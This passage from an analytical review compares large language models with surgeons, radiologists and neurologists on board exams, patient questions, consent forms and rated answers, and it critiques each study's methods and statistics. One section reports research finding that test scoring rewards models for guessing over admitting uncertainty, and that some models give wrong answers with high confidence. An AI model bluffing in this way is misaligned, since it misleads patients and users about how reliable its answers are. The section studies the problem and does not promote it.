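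GPT-4 did not do much better on another set of questions from the examination, scoring 49% while residents' averages ranged from 53% to 72% by year. In plastic surgery, *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* similarly describes a test on which ChatGPT performed like a first-year resident but worse than more advanced ones.

The reference group matters even when the year of training is the same. Goswami, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT's Performance on the Orthopaedic In-Training Examination (OITE)*, tested GPT-3.5 on questions from five years of the examination. Its annual scores ranged from 35.3% to 47.3%, significantly below the national average for first-year residents in four of the five years. But it did not score significantly below first- or second-year residents at the researchers' own hospital, and the researchers called its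 performance "statistically equivalent" to theirs. That comparison used only five annual averages per group, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Russell and colleagues report that GPT-4 averaged 70.2 on the first stage of Turkey's orthopedic board examination, while real candidates averaged 58. But on a set of American practice questions, GPT-4 scored 47.2% and residents 74.2%. Because the questions, language and candidates all differed, these results cannot show whether the Turkish examination was easier for the model or the Turkish candidates were less well prepared.

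### Against a fellow and an attending

In *Exploring ChatGPT's Efficacy in Orthopaedic Arthroplasty Questions Compared to Adult Reconstruction Surgeons*, Nieves-Lopez, Wing and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with two surgeons who specialize in hip and knee replacement, using 299 questions on those operations. One was a fellow, a qualified surgeon doing further subspecialty training, and the other was an attending, a senior surgeon, with 20 years in practice. GPT-4 got 66.9% right, the fellow 84.3% and the attending 85.3%.

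The researchers nevertheless report no statistically significant difference (p = 0.066 for the fellow and 0.399 for the attending), but they used the wrong test. It checked whether GPT-4 was more likely to be right on the questions that the surgeon also got right, not whether their scores differed. A suitable test compares how many questions each got right that the other got wrong. The fellow alone was right on 78 questions and GPT-4 alone on 26. If they had been equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a million.

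A better reason for caution is that the comparison included only one fellow and one attending. These two surgeons did better than GPT-4 on these questions, but another fellow might have scored quite differently, as the spread in the eye specialists' scores suggests.

The results by topic also suggest where subspecialty training helps most. On basic science, GPT-4 matched the fellow (both 83.3%) and scored higher than the attending (76.2%). On revision hip replacement, in which surgeons replace an artificial joint that has failed, GPT-4 scored 55.3%, the fellow 84.2% and the attending 81.6%. This evidence is tentative because there were only about 40 questions on each topic and GPT-4's scores did not vary significantly across the ten topics.

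Results were similar for hand surgery questions. In *The Performance of ChatGPT on the American Society for Surgery*, GPT-4 answered 68.9% of a professional society's self-assessment questions correctly, but examinees did better. GPT-4 was more likely to be wrong on harder questions and on questions outside basic science. It probably had less text on these subjects to learn from, as with the choice of a bariatric operation.

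### Questions with images

Surgeons work from X-rays, scans and what they see in the operating room, so their examinations include many questions with images. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Capabilities on Orthopedic Training Examinations*, 457 of 940 questions required looking at an image. Early studies often dropped such questions because the models could not process images. *ChatGPT and large language models in orthopedics* describes a study that excluded 193 of 400 questions for this reason. The remaining questions test a different mix of skills than the examiners intended.

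The arthroplasty study kept the images, which account for much of GPT-4's deficit. On text-only questions, GPT-4 scored 73.3%, the fellow 81.7% and the attending 84.7%. On questions with images, GPT-4 scored 61.9% and the surgeons about 86%, so the gap widened from roughly 10 points to 24. Nieves-Lopez and colleagues also cite a study of shoulder and elbow questions in which surgeons scored 73.9% on image questions and GPT-4 scored 53.2%. In that study, the surgeons' lead on text-only questions was not significant.

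In *Comparative Performance of ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT4 on Rhinology Standardized Board Examination*, GPT-4 outscored users of the question bank, who were mostly residents, when image questions were left out. It correctly answered 86.0% of 93 text-only questions on nose and sinus conditions, against the users' average of 76.3%, but scored 64.7% on image questions. A study that used only the text questions could truthfully report that GPT-4 beats residents, even though reading scans is a large part of the specialty.

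*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Surgical Training by Assessing GPT-4 and GPT-4o* (Maruyama, Toyama and colleagues, 2025) compared the two models with examinees on 297 questions from Japan's surgical board examination, which doctors take after three years of surgical training. Examinees averaged 90%, GPT-4o 78% and GPT-4 55%. To measure how much the images helped, the study had the models answer the 104 image questions both with and without them. GPT-4o scored 67% with the images and 62% without them, and GPT-4 scored 45% and 44%. Neither difference was significant, so the models were probably answering mostly from the text.

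GPT-4o's performance relative to the examinees varied widely by specialty. It beat them on cardiovascular surgery (98% against 91%) and narrowly on breast and endocrine surgery (93% against 90%), but was far behind on chest surgery (63% against 88%). More than half of the chest surgery questions had images, compared with about a quarter of the breast and endocrine questions. But 43% of the cardiovascular questions also had images, so images cannot fully explain the differences.

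### Patients' questions and consent forms

Seniority seems to matter much less when the task is answering patients. *Comparing ChatGPT's and surgeon's responses to thyroid-related questions from patients* (Guo, Li and colleagues) gave GPT-4, a junior specialist and a senior specialist 28 questions from a Chinese health app in July 2023, plus two unrelated ones to test the respondents. Twenty-six patients and 11 thyroid surgeons rated the answers for accuracy, comprehensiveness, compassion and satisfaction. GPT-4 scored higher than both specialists on all four.

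The model's median answer was 342 words long, compared with 75 for the junior specialist and 104 for the senior specialist. The extra length could easily explain its lead on comprehensiveness and perhaps on compassion. Raters may also have given low accuracy scores to short answers that left out something important. Because the study had only one specialist at each level, differences between the two could reflect their writing habits rather than seniority.

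Averages across several physicians can also hide such differences. Russell and colleagues describe a study in which blinded raters scored answers from ChatGPT and five attendings to ten common questions about knee replacement. For overall quality, ChatGPT averaged 4.4 out of 5 and the attendings averaged 3.6, but ChatGPT scored significantly higher than only three of the five attendings.

Surgeons also have to explain an operation in writing before a patient agrees to it. *Large Language Model−Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures* (Decker, Trang and colleagues, 2023, *JAMA Network Open*) compared 30 consent forms with text from GPT-3.5. Thirty surgeons at a San Francisco hospital had written one form each, five for each of six common operations, including gallbladder removal and knee replacement. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain the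 risks, benefits and alternatives of each operation at a sixth-grade reading level.

Surgeons who did not know the source scored each part of the text from 0 (incorrect) to 3 (complete). GPT-3.5 averaged 2.2 overall and the surgeons 1.6. Nearly all of the difference came from two parts:

| Part of the form | GPT-3.5 | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Benefits | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Alternatives | 2.7 | 1.4 |
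| Overall impression | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The reviewers found an inaccuracy in three of the surgeons' 30 forms and in none of GPT-3.5's six. The model's text was somewhat, but not significantly, easier to read, and neither the model nor any surgeon wrote at a sixth-grade reading level.

These surgeons were fully qualified, and their hospital had trained them in writing consent forms the year before. But they were doing routine paperwork, not trying to write the best possible explanation. Some forms just recorded that the surgeon had discussed the risks and alternatives with the patient. Such a form would have scored badly even if the conversation had been excellent. The study is good evidence that GPT-3.5 can write more complete consent forms than surgeons usually do, but not that it knows more about the operations.

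*Large language models in patient education* describes a study with the opposite result, in which plastic surgeons rated ChatGPT's consent documents for eyelid surgery below the originals for accuracy, informativeness and accessibility. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that LLM editing made Korean consent forms for liver surgery easier to read on two measures, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower.

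### Radiologists with more experience and lower scores

More experienced physicians do not always score higher. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support in Multidisciplinary Breast Cancer*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 yes-or-no questions from two breast cancer guidelines. The radiologists who answered them were three residents (one to five years of experience), three fellows (five to ten) and three attendings (more than ten). Nine LLMs answered each question three times. The researchers scored each model and each group of radiologists out of 3 for agreement with the guidelines.

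| Group | Imaging questions (24) | Diagnosis and treatment questions (26) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4 | 2.79 | 2.77 | 2.78 |
| Attendings | 2.46 | 2.81 | 2.64 |
| Residents | 2.50 | 2.77 | 2.64 |
| Fellows | 2.04 | 2.81 | 2.44 |

Across all 50 questions, GPT-4o scored significantly higher than every group of radiologists. GPT-4 scored significantly higher than the fellows, who had five to ten years of experience, but not than any other group, including the radiologists with fewer than five years. This is probably because three people are too few to represent a level of training. The differences between the groups of radiologists were also not significant. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the residents had studied the guidelines more recently.

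The questions also favored the models because, as in the eye examination, their writers had already done much of the diagnostic work. One put an ultrasound image into words, asking whether an oval lesion with an uneven texture and unclear edges could belong in a particular category of suspicion. The radiologists also had just 30 minutes for all 50 questions and could not consult the guidelines.

### Choosing a fair comparator

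The right comparison group depends on what people will use the model for. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could help where eye specialists are hard to reach. The alternative there is usually a general practitioner, a nurse or a junior doctor, so the two junior doctors' scores of 44% and 41% are more relevant than the specialists' median. But these two are a poor stand-in for general practitioners, who regularly see patients with eye problems. Few of these studies included general practitioners, although one on sleeve gastrectomy compared chatbots with general practitioners, surgeons and fellows.

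A study aid should be compared with the residents who would use it, separately for each year of training. A first-year orthopedic resident might learn something from a model that scores 47%, but a fourth-year resident would mostly be correcting it. For consent forms, it is fair to compare a model's drafts with routine forms because those are what patients currently get. In practice a surgeon would check the model's draft before using it, so Decker and colleagues recommend also testing drafts that surgeons have reviewed.

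A model meant to advise specialists should be compared with experienced surgeons in the same subspecialty, on questions that include images. Even a model that scores lower than they do could be useful if it makes different mistakes. In the arthroplasty study, GPT-4 was right on 26 of the 47 questions that the fellow got wrong, and on 27 of the 44 that the attending got wrong. But it was wrong on 78 questions that the fellow got right. To benefit, the fellow would have had to recognize when to trust GPT-4's answer over their own, and the study did not test whether a surgeon can do that.

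## The answering conditions: chatbots and surgeons on sleeve gastrectomy

Physicians can also score lower than a model because of how they have to answer. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, Amirreza Izadi and colleagues at a teaching hospital in Tehran asked seven chatbots and a group of bariatric clinicians 40 patient questions about sleeve gastrectomy. The chatbots scored significantly higher, but they answered in written English, while the clinicians answered aloud in Persian during an examination. The team posted a first version in October 2024 and published the paper in the *Journal of Obesity* in February 2026.

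### How each side answered

Izadi and colleagues collected 200 questions from social media, patient forums and the websites of surgical societies. They dropped any that were repetitive, unclear, very general or very specialized, and three surgeons helped reduce the remaining 80 to 40. They write that they selected questions that "chatbots are realistically expected to answer correctly", since patients usually take such questions to the internet. That suits a study of patient education, but it left out the questions chatbots were most likely to get wrong.

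Two surgeons wrote an answer key from clinical guidelines, using systematic reviews or the question-and-answer pages of two surgical societies where the guidelines gave no answer. Some of the study's questions came from the same kind of page. The chatbots' training data probably included many of these pages, and Bing and Perplexity could search the web for them. For part of the test, the chatbots may therefore have had access to both the question and the official answer, the kind of contamination that Thirunavukarasu and colleagues tried to avoid.

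The clinicians were four surgeons who had each performed more than 50 sleeve gastrectomies in the previous year, nine fellows with at least six months of training, and two general practitioners who guide patients through the approval process for surgery. In March 2024, they came to a set location and answered the questions aloud. Two surgical interns transcribed the recordings word for word. The paper mentions no time limit, notes or reference books, so the clinicians presumably answered from memory.

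The researchers entered the questions in English into late-2023 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), Bard, Bing, Claude, Llama and Perplexity. They used a separate browser tab for each question and ran the whole set twice, which produced 560 chatbot answers. Two surgeons then scored every answer against the key:

- 3: accurate and comprehensive
- 2: accurate but incomplete
- 1: partly accurate
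- 0: inaccurate, or missing key information
- −1: completely inaccurate, potentially harmful or misleading

So a short answer could be entirely correct and still score no more than 2. A panel of three surgeons decided that a missing answer or an "I don't know" would score −1, the same as a harmful answer.

The researchers removed the names from the answers, but this could not blind the raters because every Persian answer came from a clinician and every English one from a chatbot. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that having surgeons both write the key and score the answers may have favored the chatbots' more structured replies.

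### The scores

The chatbots averaged 2.55 and the clinicians 1.92 (p < 0.001). The table shows the averages by topic.

| Topic | Surgeons | Fellows | General practitioners | All seven chatbots | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected results | 2.67 | 2.26 | 2.11 | 2.62 | 3.00 |
| Preparation | 2.42 | 1.42 | 1.58 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Recovery | 2.50 | 1.90 | 2.33 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| Risks and complications | 1.86 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 2.55 | 2.93 |
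| Lifestyle | 2.25 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| All 40 questions | 2.36 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 2.55 | 2.94 |

Fellows gave most of the clinicians' answers and scored lowest, which lowered the clinicians' average. The chatbots led the clinicians as a whole by 0.63 points, but led the surgeons alone by 0.19. The surgeons did slightly better than the average chatbot on expected results and clearly better on preparation. They were furthest behind on risks and complications. Questions about risks tend to call for a list, and a surgeon speaking from memory may name only the most common complications.

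The general practitioners scored a little higher than the fellows, though not significantly. Izadi and colleagues suggest this is because general practitioners answer patients' questions every day, while fellows may concentrate on the operation itself.

The chatbots' average also combines different scores, from 2.15 for Llama to 2.94 for GPT-4, and a patient would normally ask only one chatbot. GPT-4 scored 0.58 points higher than the surgeons, nearly as large a lead as the chatbots had over all the clinicians. GPT-4's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.216), but with only four surgeons the study could easily have missed a real difference.

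GPT-4 lost only about five of a possible 240 points, and GPT-3.5, which averaged 2.91, lost about seven. This is another ceiling effect, with questions too easy to show which of the two models was better. It also affects the measure of consistency. The two runs produced identical scores on 95% of questions for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4, but both models' reliability was only "fair" on the researchers' statistic. That statistic compares the variation between runs with the variation between questions, and scores hardly varied between questions because nearly every answer scored 3. The other chatbots were less consistent, with identical scores on 47.5% to 62.5% of questions.

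The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Fifteen clinicians answering 40 questions would give 600 answers, but the percentages are based on 640. A tenth fellow would explain the difference. The paper gives the fellows' 85 incorrect answers as 21.25%, which implies 400 answers, or 40 each from ten fellows. The clinicians' average also works out at 1.92 with ten fellows and 1.93 with nine.

In the 2024 version, Izadi and colleagues reported that 9.84% of the clinicians' incorrect answers (63 of 111) were potentially harmful or misleading. The correct figure is 57%; 9.84% is the share of all 640 answers. The published version corrects this but gives the chatbots' error rate as both 5.36% and 5.71%. The second figure is correct (32 of 560 answers). Neither mistake changes the ranking.

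### Speaking and writing

People often leave things out when they speak. *Can Large Language Models Imitate Human Speech for Clinical Assessment?* (2026) gives an example from a study of cognitive testing, in which one person described the same happy event in writing and aloud. The written account covers a grandchild's visit, a packed lunch in the park, the cherry blossoms, the child running around and an ice cream on the way home. The spoken account omits the running and the ice cream and adds several hesitations. This is only one person, but both accounts could be equally accurate, and the written one might still score 3 on the Tehran scale and the spoken one 2.

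The published averages, standard deviations and error counts allow a rough estimate of how much completeness mattered in Tehran. About 76% of the chatbots' answers and 46% of the clinicians' earned the top score, while about 11% of the chatbots' and 26% of the clinicians' were accurate but incomplete. If those incomplete answers had earned full marks, the chatbots would have averaged about 2.66 and the clinicians 2.18, narrowing the gap from 0.63 to 0.48.

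On this estimate, missing detail accounts for about a quarter of the gap. The true share is probably larger, because an answer that left out key information could score 0. But the clinicians also seem to have made more mistakes. By the same estimate, about 73% of their answers were fully accurate, compared with 88% of the chatbots' answers.

An oral examination also tests more than knowledge. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, a systematic review in medical education, found correlations of 0.10 to 0.74 between scores on oral examinations and scores on written or practical ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings of candidates. The review attributes the imperfect correlations to the distinct skills that oral examinations test, such as clinical reasoning and communication. In Tehran, the clinicians had to speak fluently under examination conditions but earned no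 credit for communicating well, because the raters scored transcripts for accuracy and completeness.

The comparison is arguably realistic, since patients in a clinic do get spoken answers from memory. That is a good argument for a hospital deciding whether patients should also have a chatbot to use at home. A patient who asks about vitamins at the end of an appointment may well get a less complete answer than GPT-4 would write.

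In a clinic appointment, unlike in the examination in Tehran, a surgeon can look at the patient's notes, ask what the patient is worried about, and hand over a leaflet. The patient can also ask follow-up questions, so the surgeon can expand on a short first answer.

A longer spoken answer may not help the patient much either. In the randomized trial *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, patients recalled only 27.8% of what a physician had just told them in discharge instructions. *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* cites earlier estimates that patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of medical information. Its own results did not support figures that high, but patients given four instructions would almost certainly forget one or two.

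A surgeon who gives only the two most important points may therefore be communicating well, although that answer would score lower on the Tehran scale. The chatbots' written answers do have an advantage, because patients can reread them. *Improving best practice for patients receiving hospital discharge letters*, a 2019 review, found that patients may not retain purely spoken information and that adding a written version may help them understand it. Clinicians can provide written information too, so this advantage is not specific to chatbots.

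The result can change when researchers test conversation. In *Performance Comparison of Junior Residents and ChatGPT* (2024), residents and GPT-4 interviewed people trained to play patients, in a format Taiwan uses for clinical skills exams. GPT-4 scored slightly but not significantly higher on the checklist. Both the simulated patients and two senior clinicians who observed rated the residents' communication significantly higher.

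Results are easier to interpret when both sides answer under the same conditions. In the German study by Vedder and colleagues, GPT-4o and the specialists wrote their answers in the same language, and the blinded expert found the answers similarly accurate and complete. The specialists still worked quickly, averaging 54 seconds on easy questions and 126 on hard ones. On a scale where 3 was the ideal length, patients rated the specialists' answers 2.4, a little short, and the model's 3.4, a little long.

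Researchers can also remove differences in style before the rating. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) edited existing answers from CancerCare, an American support organization, to look like a model's. The edits removed the organization's name and links, added a summary sentence before each paragraph, and turned some of the text into lists, but kept the medical content. Physicians could then compare the content without being swayed by the format. Similar editing would have made the Tehran transcripts easier to compare with the chatbots' answers, but it could not have restored anything the clinicians forgot to mention.

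### Persian and English

The Tehran team checked the wording of its translated questions with surgical residents and patients awaiting surgery. But patients in Tehran would mostly ask a chatbot in Persian, and the study did not test how well the chatbots answer in that language.

*PersianMedQA* (2025), a set of medical multiple-choice questions in Persian and English, suggests the language of the question matters more for weaker models. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, got 83.09% right in Persian and 80.71% in English. Most models did worse in Persian, some much worse. Meditron3-8B, a small model adapted for medicine, dropped from 50.00% in English to 38.67%.

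GPT-4 might therefore have kept its high score in Persian, although it is older than GPT-4.1 and may have been weaker in the language. Llama, which already had the lowest score, would probably have done worse. The chatbots averaged 2.55 answering in English, while the clinicians averaged 1.92 answering in the language they use with patients.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Medical examiners have long argued about how to score candidates who admit they don't know an answer. Dutch medical schools used to give students a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, each with a question-mark option for "I don't know". A correct answer earned one point, a question mark earned none, and a wrong answer lost points.

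Even under this rule, scores reflected more than knowledge. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,914 students who took both this test and a newer one without the question-mark option. Among students with similar scores on the old test, those who had used the question mark more often generally did better on the new one, probably because they had known more than their cautious answers showed. The effect was about twice as strong among first-year students as among fifth-years.

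*The don't know option in progress testing* describes the choice of whether to offer a "don't know" option as one between bias and random error. Scores partly reflect people's willingness to take risks when the option is offered, and lucky guesses when it isn't.

The Tehran rule had both problems. Because "I don't know" earned the lowest possible score, a guess could never score lower, and a partly correct guess would score higher. The paper does not indicate whether the clinicians knew about the rule. If they did, it encouraged them to bluff, and if they didn't, it penalized anyone who was honest. In practice, a doctor who says "I don't know, but I'll find out" is much safer than one who makes up an answer.

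Developers have a similar problem when they test LLMs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure.

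Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold and set the penalty for wrong answers to match it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives an example with a threshold of 75%. A right answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses three. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, on average. This is higher than the zero for "I don't know" only when *p* is above 75%.

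Some models still rarely abstain when they can't determine the answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) replaced the correct option in 500 questions from MedMCQA, the Indian question bank, with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models, which included GPT-5 and GPT-4o, varied widely in how often they chose this option, and some kept picking wrong answers with high confidence. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra et al., 2026) also found that even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Giving them an explicit option to abstain helped much more than using a larger model or more elaborate instructions.

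Vedder and colleagues similarly told GPT-4o to answer "I don't know" instead of making up facts. The Tehran study mentions no such instruction, so its chatbots probably answered almost everything, which was the best strategy under its scoring rule.

However, the rule cannot explain the chatbots' lead. The clinicians gave 63 answers that scored −1. Even if all of them were "I don't know", rescoring them as 0 would add 63 points across 640 answers. This would raise the clinicians' average by about 0.10, to 2.02, and the chatbots would still be about 0.53 ahead. Leaving those answers out altogether would raise the average to about 2.24, still about 0.3 behind the chatbots, but it would let the clinicians skip their hardest questions while the chatbots had to answer all of theirs.

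Izadi and colleagues report that the chatbots gave fewer misleading and potentially harmful answers than the clinicians, 16 of 560 (2.9%) compared with 63 of 640 (9.8%). But the clinicians' count includes every missing answer and every "I don't know", and the paper does not report how many there were. The share of clinicians' answers that could have harmed a patient is therefore unknown, and may be well below 9.8%.

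Some of the chatbots' errors are also hard to judge. Bard, for example, told patients that they could return to running and heavy lifting within the fourth week after surgery. The Tehran hospital has them wait at least eight weeks, and the guidelines that the researchers cite advise against lifting more than 15 pounds for the first six. But there is no consensus on when to start exercising, and hospitals' rules range from seven days to six months or more.

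### Readability

The chatbots' answers were hard to read. Researchers usually estimate readability with formulas based on sentence and word length. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level converts these into an American school grade, and Flesch Reading Ease gives a score that is higher for easier text. American health authorities recommend writing for patients at about a sixth-grade level, which *Evaluation of large language model–generated information in diabetes health patient education* (2026) equates with a Reading Ease score of at least 80.

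The seven chatbots in the Tehran study had an average readability score of 36.5, and their grade levels ranged from 11th grade to the first year of college. Bard was the easiest to read (45.9) and GPT-3.5 the hardest (29.6). These formulas are crude. They count a word like "gastrectomy" as difficult even for patients about to have the operation, and they don't measure whether an explanation is clear. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to come from medical terms alone.

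Izadi and colleagues conclude that the better chatbots wrote more difficult text. This conclusion depends entirely on the two ChatGPT models, which scored highest and wrote the hardest text. Among the other five, Llama's answers were the hardest to read and scored lowest. Results from only seven chatbots provide little evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

The researchers could not compare the chatbots with the clinicians on readability, because the clinicians answered in Persian. The clinicians might have done better on this measure, since people tend to use shorter sentences and simpler words when they speak.

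A patient can also ask a chatbot for a simpler answer, which the Tehran study did not test. *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials* (2026) found that ChatGPT's answers about breast cancer surgery were at a 10th-grade reading level by default and a 5.8 grade level when it was asked to simplify them, compared with 10.8 for existing online materials. But patients have to know they can ask, and those who struggle most with reading may be the least likely to ask.

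More recent results are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Versus Professional Society Patient Education Materials* (2026) compared ChatGPT's texts with those of professional societies on 25 topics in each of four specialties. ChatGPT's were easier to read in surgery (grade level 6.5 against 9.8), anesthesiology and ophthalmology, but harder in gastroenterology (10.4 against 8.7). *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies and found only three results at a sixth-grade level. Most materials were understandable but did poorly on actionability, which is how clearly they tell patients what to do.

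Readability can also vary with a chatbot's version and how people access it. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) found that answers from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, were easier to read than those from ordinary ChatGPT. GPT-5.4's answers were harder to read in ChatGPT than through OpenAI's programming interface, whereas GPT-5.3's were easier to read in ChatGPT. Many researchers, including Vedder and colleagues, collect answers through the programming interface, so the text they score may be easier or harder to read than what patients see in ChatGPT.

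## The ratings: dementia answers judged by specialists and families

Written answers to patients' questions have no answer key, so their scores depend on who rates them and what the researchers ask the raters to judge. In the Alzheimer's study by Zeng et al., five neurologists and five relatives of patients rated the same answers. The neurologists rated the models' answers higher than those written by their colleagues, while the relatives gave both sets the same average score.

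| Panel and quality rated | GPT | Neurologists | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologists: accuracy | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.04 |
| Neurologists: comprehensiveness | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.11 |
| Neurologists: ease of understanding | 4.4 | 3.9 | below 0.001 |
| Neurologists: satisfaction | 4.4 | 4.0 | below 0.001 |
| **Neurologists: overall** | **4.4** | **3.9** | **below 0.001** |
| Relatives: ease of understanding | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.62 |
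| Relatives: usefulness | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Relatives: satisfaction | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.57 |
| **Relatives: overall** | **3.9** | **3.9** | **0.75** |

The neurologists on the panel responded to eight statements about each answer. One was about accuracy, one about comprehensiveness, three about how easy the answer was to understand, and three about how satisfied the neurologists were with it. Accuracy therefore makes up only an eighth of the overall scores, while clarity and satisfaction make up three quarters.

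The panel rated the models higher on accuracy, by the widest margin of the four qualities. But the models scored 4.3 or 4.4 on every quality, which may reflect a halo effect, where a rater's general impression of an answer influences each separate score. The models led by 0.4 on both comprehensiveness and satisfaction, but only the satisfaction gap was significant, probably because satisfaction was measured with more statements and so had three times as many ratings.

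The neurologists' written comments were largely about communication. They complained that some of their colleagues' answers used too much jargon or read like templates. One answer divided the disease into three stages lasting 12 years in total, which a family could take as a forecast of how long the patient would live. They had fewer complaints about the models, though one GPT answer about avoiding medication side effects gave confusing advice on diet and lifestyle.

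GPT-3.5 averaged 4.3 and GPT-4 averaged 4.4, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.51). On accuracy alone, GPT-3.5 scored 4.1 and GPT-4 scored 4.5, which was not a significant difference either. This 0.4 gap is two thirds as large as the models' lead over the neurologists on accuracy, so 14 questions were probably too few to tell the two models apart.

### Length and translation

The models' answers averaged 669 characters and the neurologists' 578, a difference of about 16%. The neurologists' answers varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of 717 characters compared with 219 for the models. Since length can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means that a few answers were very long and most were well below 578 characters. A rater would usually have been comparing a medium-length GPT answer with a shorter one from a neurologist.

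Professionals translated the models' English answers into Chinese and checked the wording before the panels saw them. The neurologists on the panel found these answers easier to understand than those GPT wrote directly in Chinese (4.6 against 4.1) and more satisfying (4.5 against 4.2), but no more accurate (4.3 for both). Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT performs better in English, but the translators may also have improved the prose, and the study's data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

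Half of the models' answers therefore received help that the neurologists' answers presumably did not. The fairer comparison uses the answers GPT wrote in Chinese, and it reduces the models' lead on ease of understanding from 0.5 to 0.2. The paper gives these answers an overall score of 4.4, which must be a mistake because none of the four scores it combines is above 4.3. Weighting those scores by the number of statements gives about 4.2. With that score, GPT's overall lead over the neurologists falls from roughly 0.5 to 0.3.

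### Who was on the panels

Zeng and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient to measure agreement within each panel. It is 1 when raters separate better answers from worse ones in exactly the same way, and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. The researchers treated values below 0.5 as low and above 0.9 as excellent.

The neurologists' coefficient was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.85 to 0.99. The relatives' was 0.89, but its interval ran from 0.48 to 0.99, or from low to almost perfect agreement. Both coefficients describe the average of five raters, which is steadier than any one person's scores. By the standard conversion, a single relative's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.62.

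The relatives were an unusual group of carers. Four of the five were women, their average age was 31, and three were students. Two had master's degrees and one had a bachelor's. Participants had to be between 18 and 55, which ruled out most patients' spouses. Education may have affected the ratings, because *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, describes a study in which college-educated patients were somewhat less likely than others to prefer AI answers.

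The neurologists on the panel had practiced for almost 20 years on average, compared with about 13 for the colleagues whose answers they scored. Senior doctors may be stricter about omissions by less experienced colleagues than patients' families would be.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the relatives saw no difference because they knew too little medicine to judge the professional depth of an answer. That is plausible for accuracy, which the relatives could not check. But people who care for someone with Alzheimer's disease every day are arguably better judges than neurologists of whether advice is useful, and they scored both sides' answers almost equally on usefulness too. The panel had only five relatives, so a larger one could easily reach a different result.

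### A rater who could spot the AI

In *Doctor AI?*, Moore, Magnante and colleagues (2024) ran a much smaller study of questions about dementia and aging. Two clinicians proposed the questions they heard most often from patients and families and chose five. Three other clinicians and GPT-3.5 wrote answers, and another clinician rated them all from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, relevance, depth and ease of understanding. The four clinicians who wrote or rated answers were clinical neuropsychologists, psychologists who specialize in how brain disorders affect thinking.

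GPT-3.5 averaged 4.6, and the three clinicians averaged 4.3, 4.2 and 3.9. Its lead over the best clinician is six or seven points out of a possible 125, all awarded by one person, and is smaller than the gap between the best and worst clinicians. GPT-3.5 had the top-rated answer to two of the five questions and came third out of four on another.

Length is unlikely to explain the lead, because the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the clinicians' average word count for each question. They did this so that the rater could not identify the AI's answers by their length.

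The rater still picked it out on four of the five questions. Someone guessing at random among four answers would get at least four of five right only about 1.6% of the time (5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵ = 16/1,024), so the rater is unlikely to have been guessing.

The rater's reasons concerned style and sources. One GPT-3.5 answer did not sound like a trained professional, another seemed to contain "internet information" and too much extra content, and a third was slightly more general than the rest. On the question the rater got wrong, a clinician's answer began with "yes", which the rater did not expect from a clinician.

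A specialist recognized four of GPT-3.5's five answers even though names had been removed and lengths matched. This probably did not inflate GPT-3.5's score, because the recognized answers averaged 4.5 and the unrecognized one scored 4.8. But five questions are too few to show whether recognition changed the ratings, and a different rater might have been harsher on answers that seemed to come from a machine.

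In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants rated answers as more empathic when they thought a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. Chatbot answers that the researchers had labeled as a physician's got the highest empathy ratings. If raters in a supposedly blinded study can tell which answers are the model's, the same bias could lower the model's scores.

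Zeng and colleagues did not report asking their raters to guess which answers came from models. Each question came with eight answers, four of them from GPT models, and the models' answers were much more uniform in length than the neurologists'. After a few questions, an attentive neurologist might well have noticed that the models' answers resembled one another.

### Long and kind answers on Reddit

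The best-known comparison of this type is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, April 2023). The researchers randomly drew 195 questions that physicians had already answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check their credentials. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

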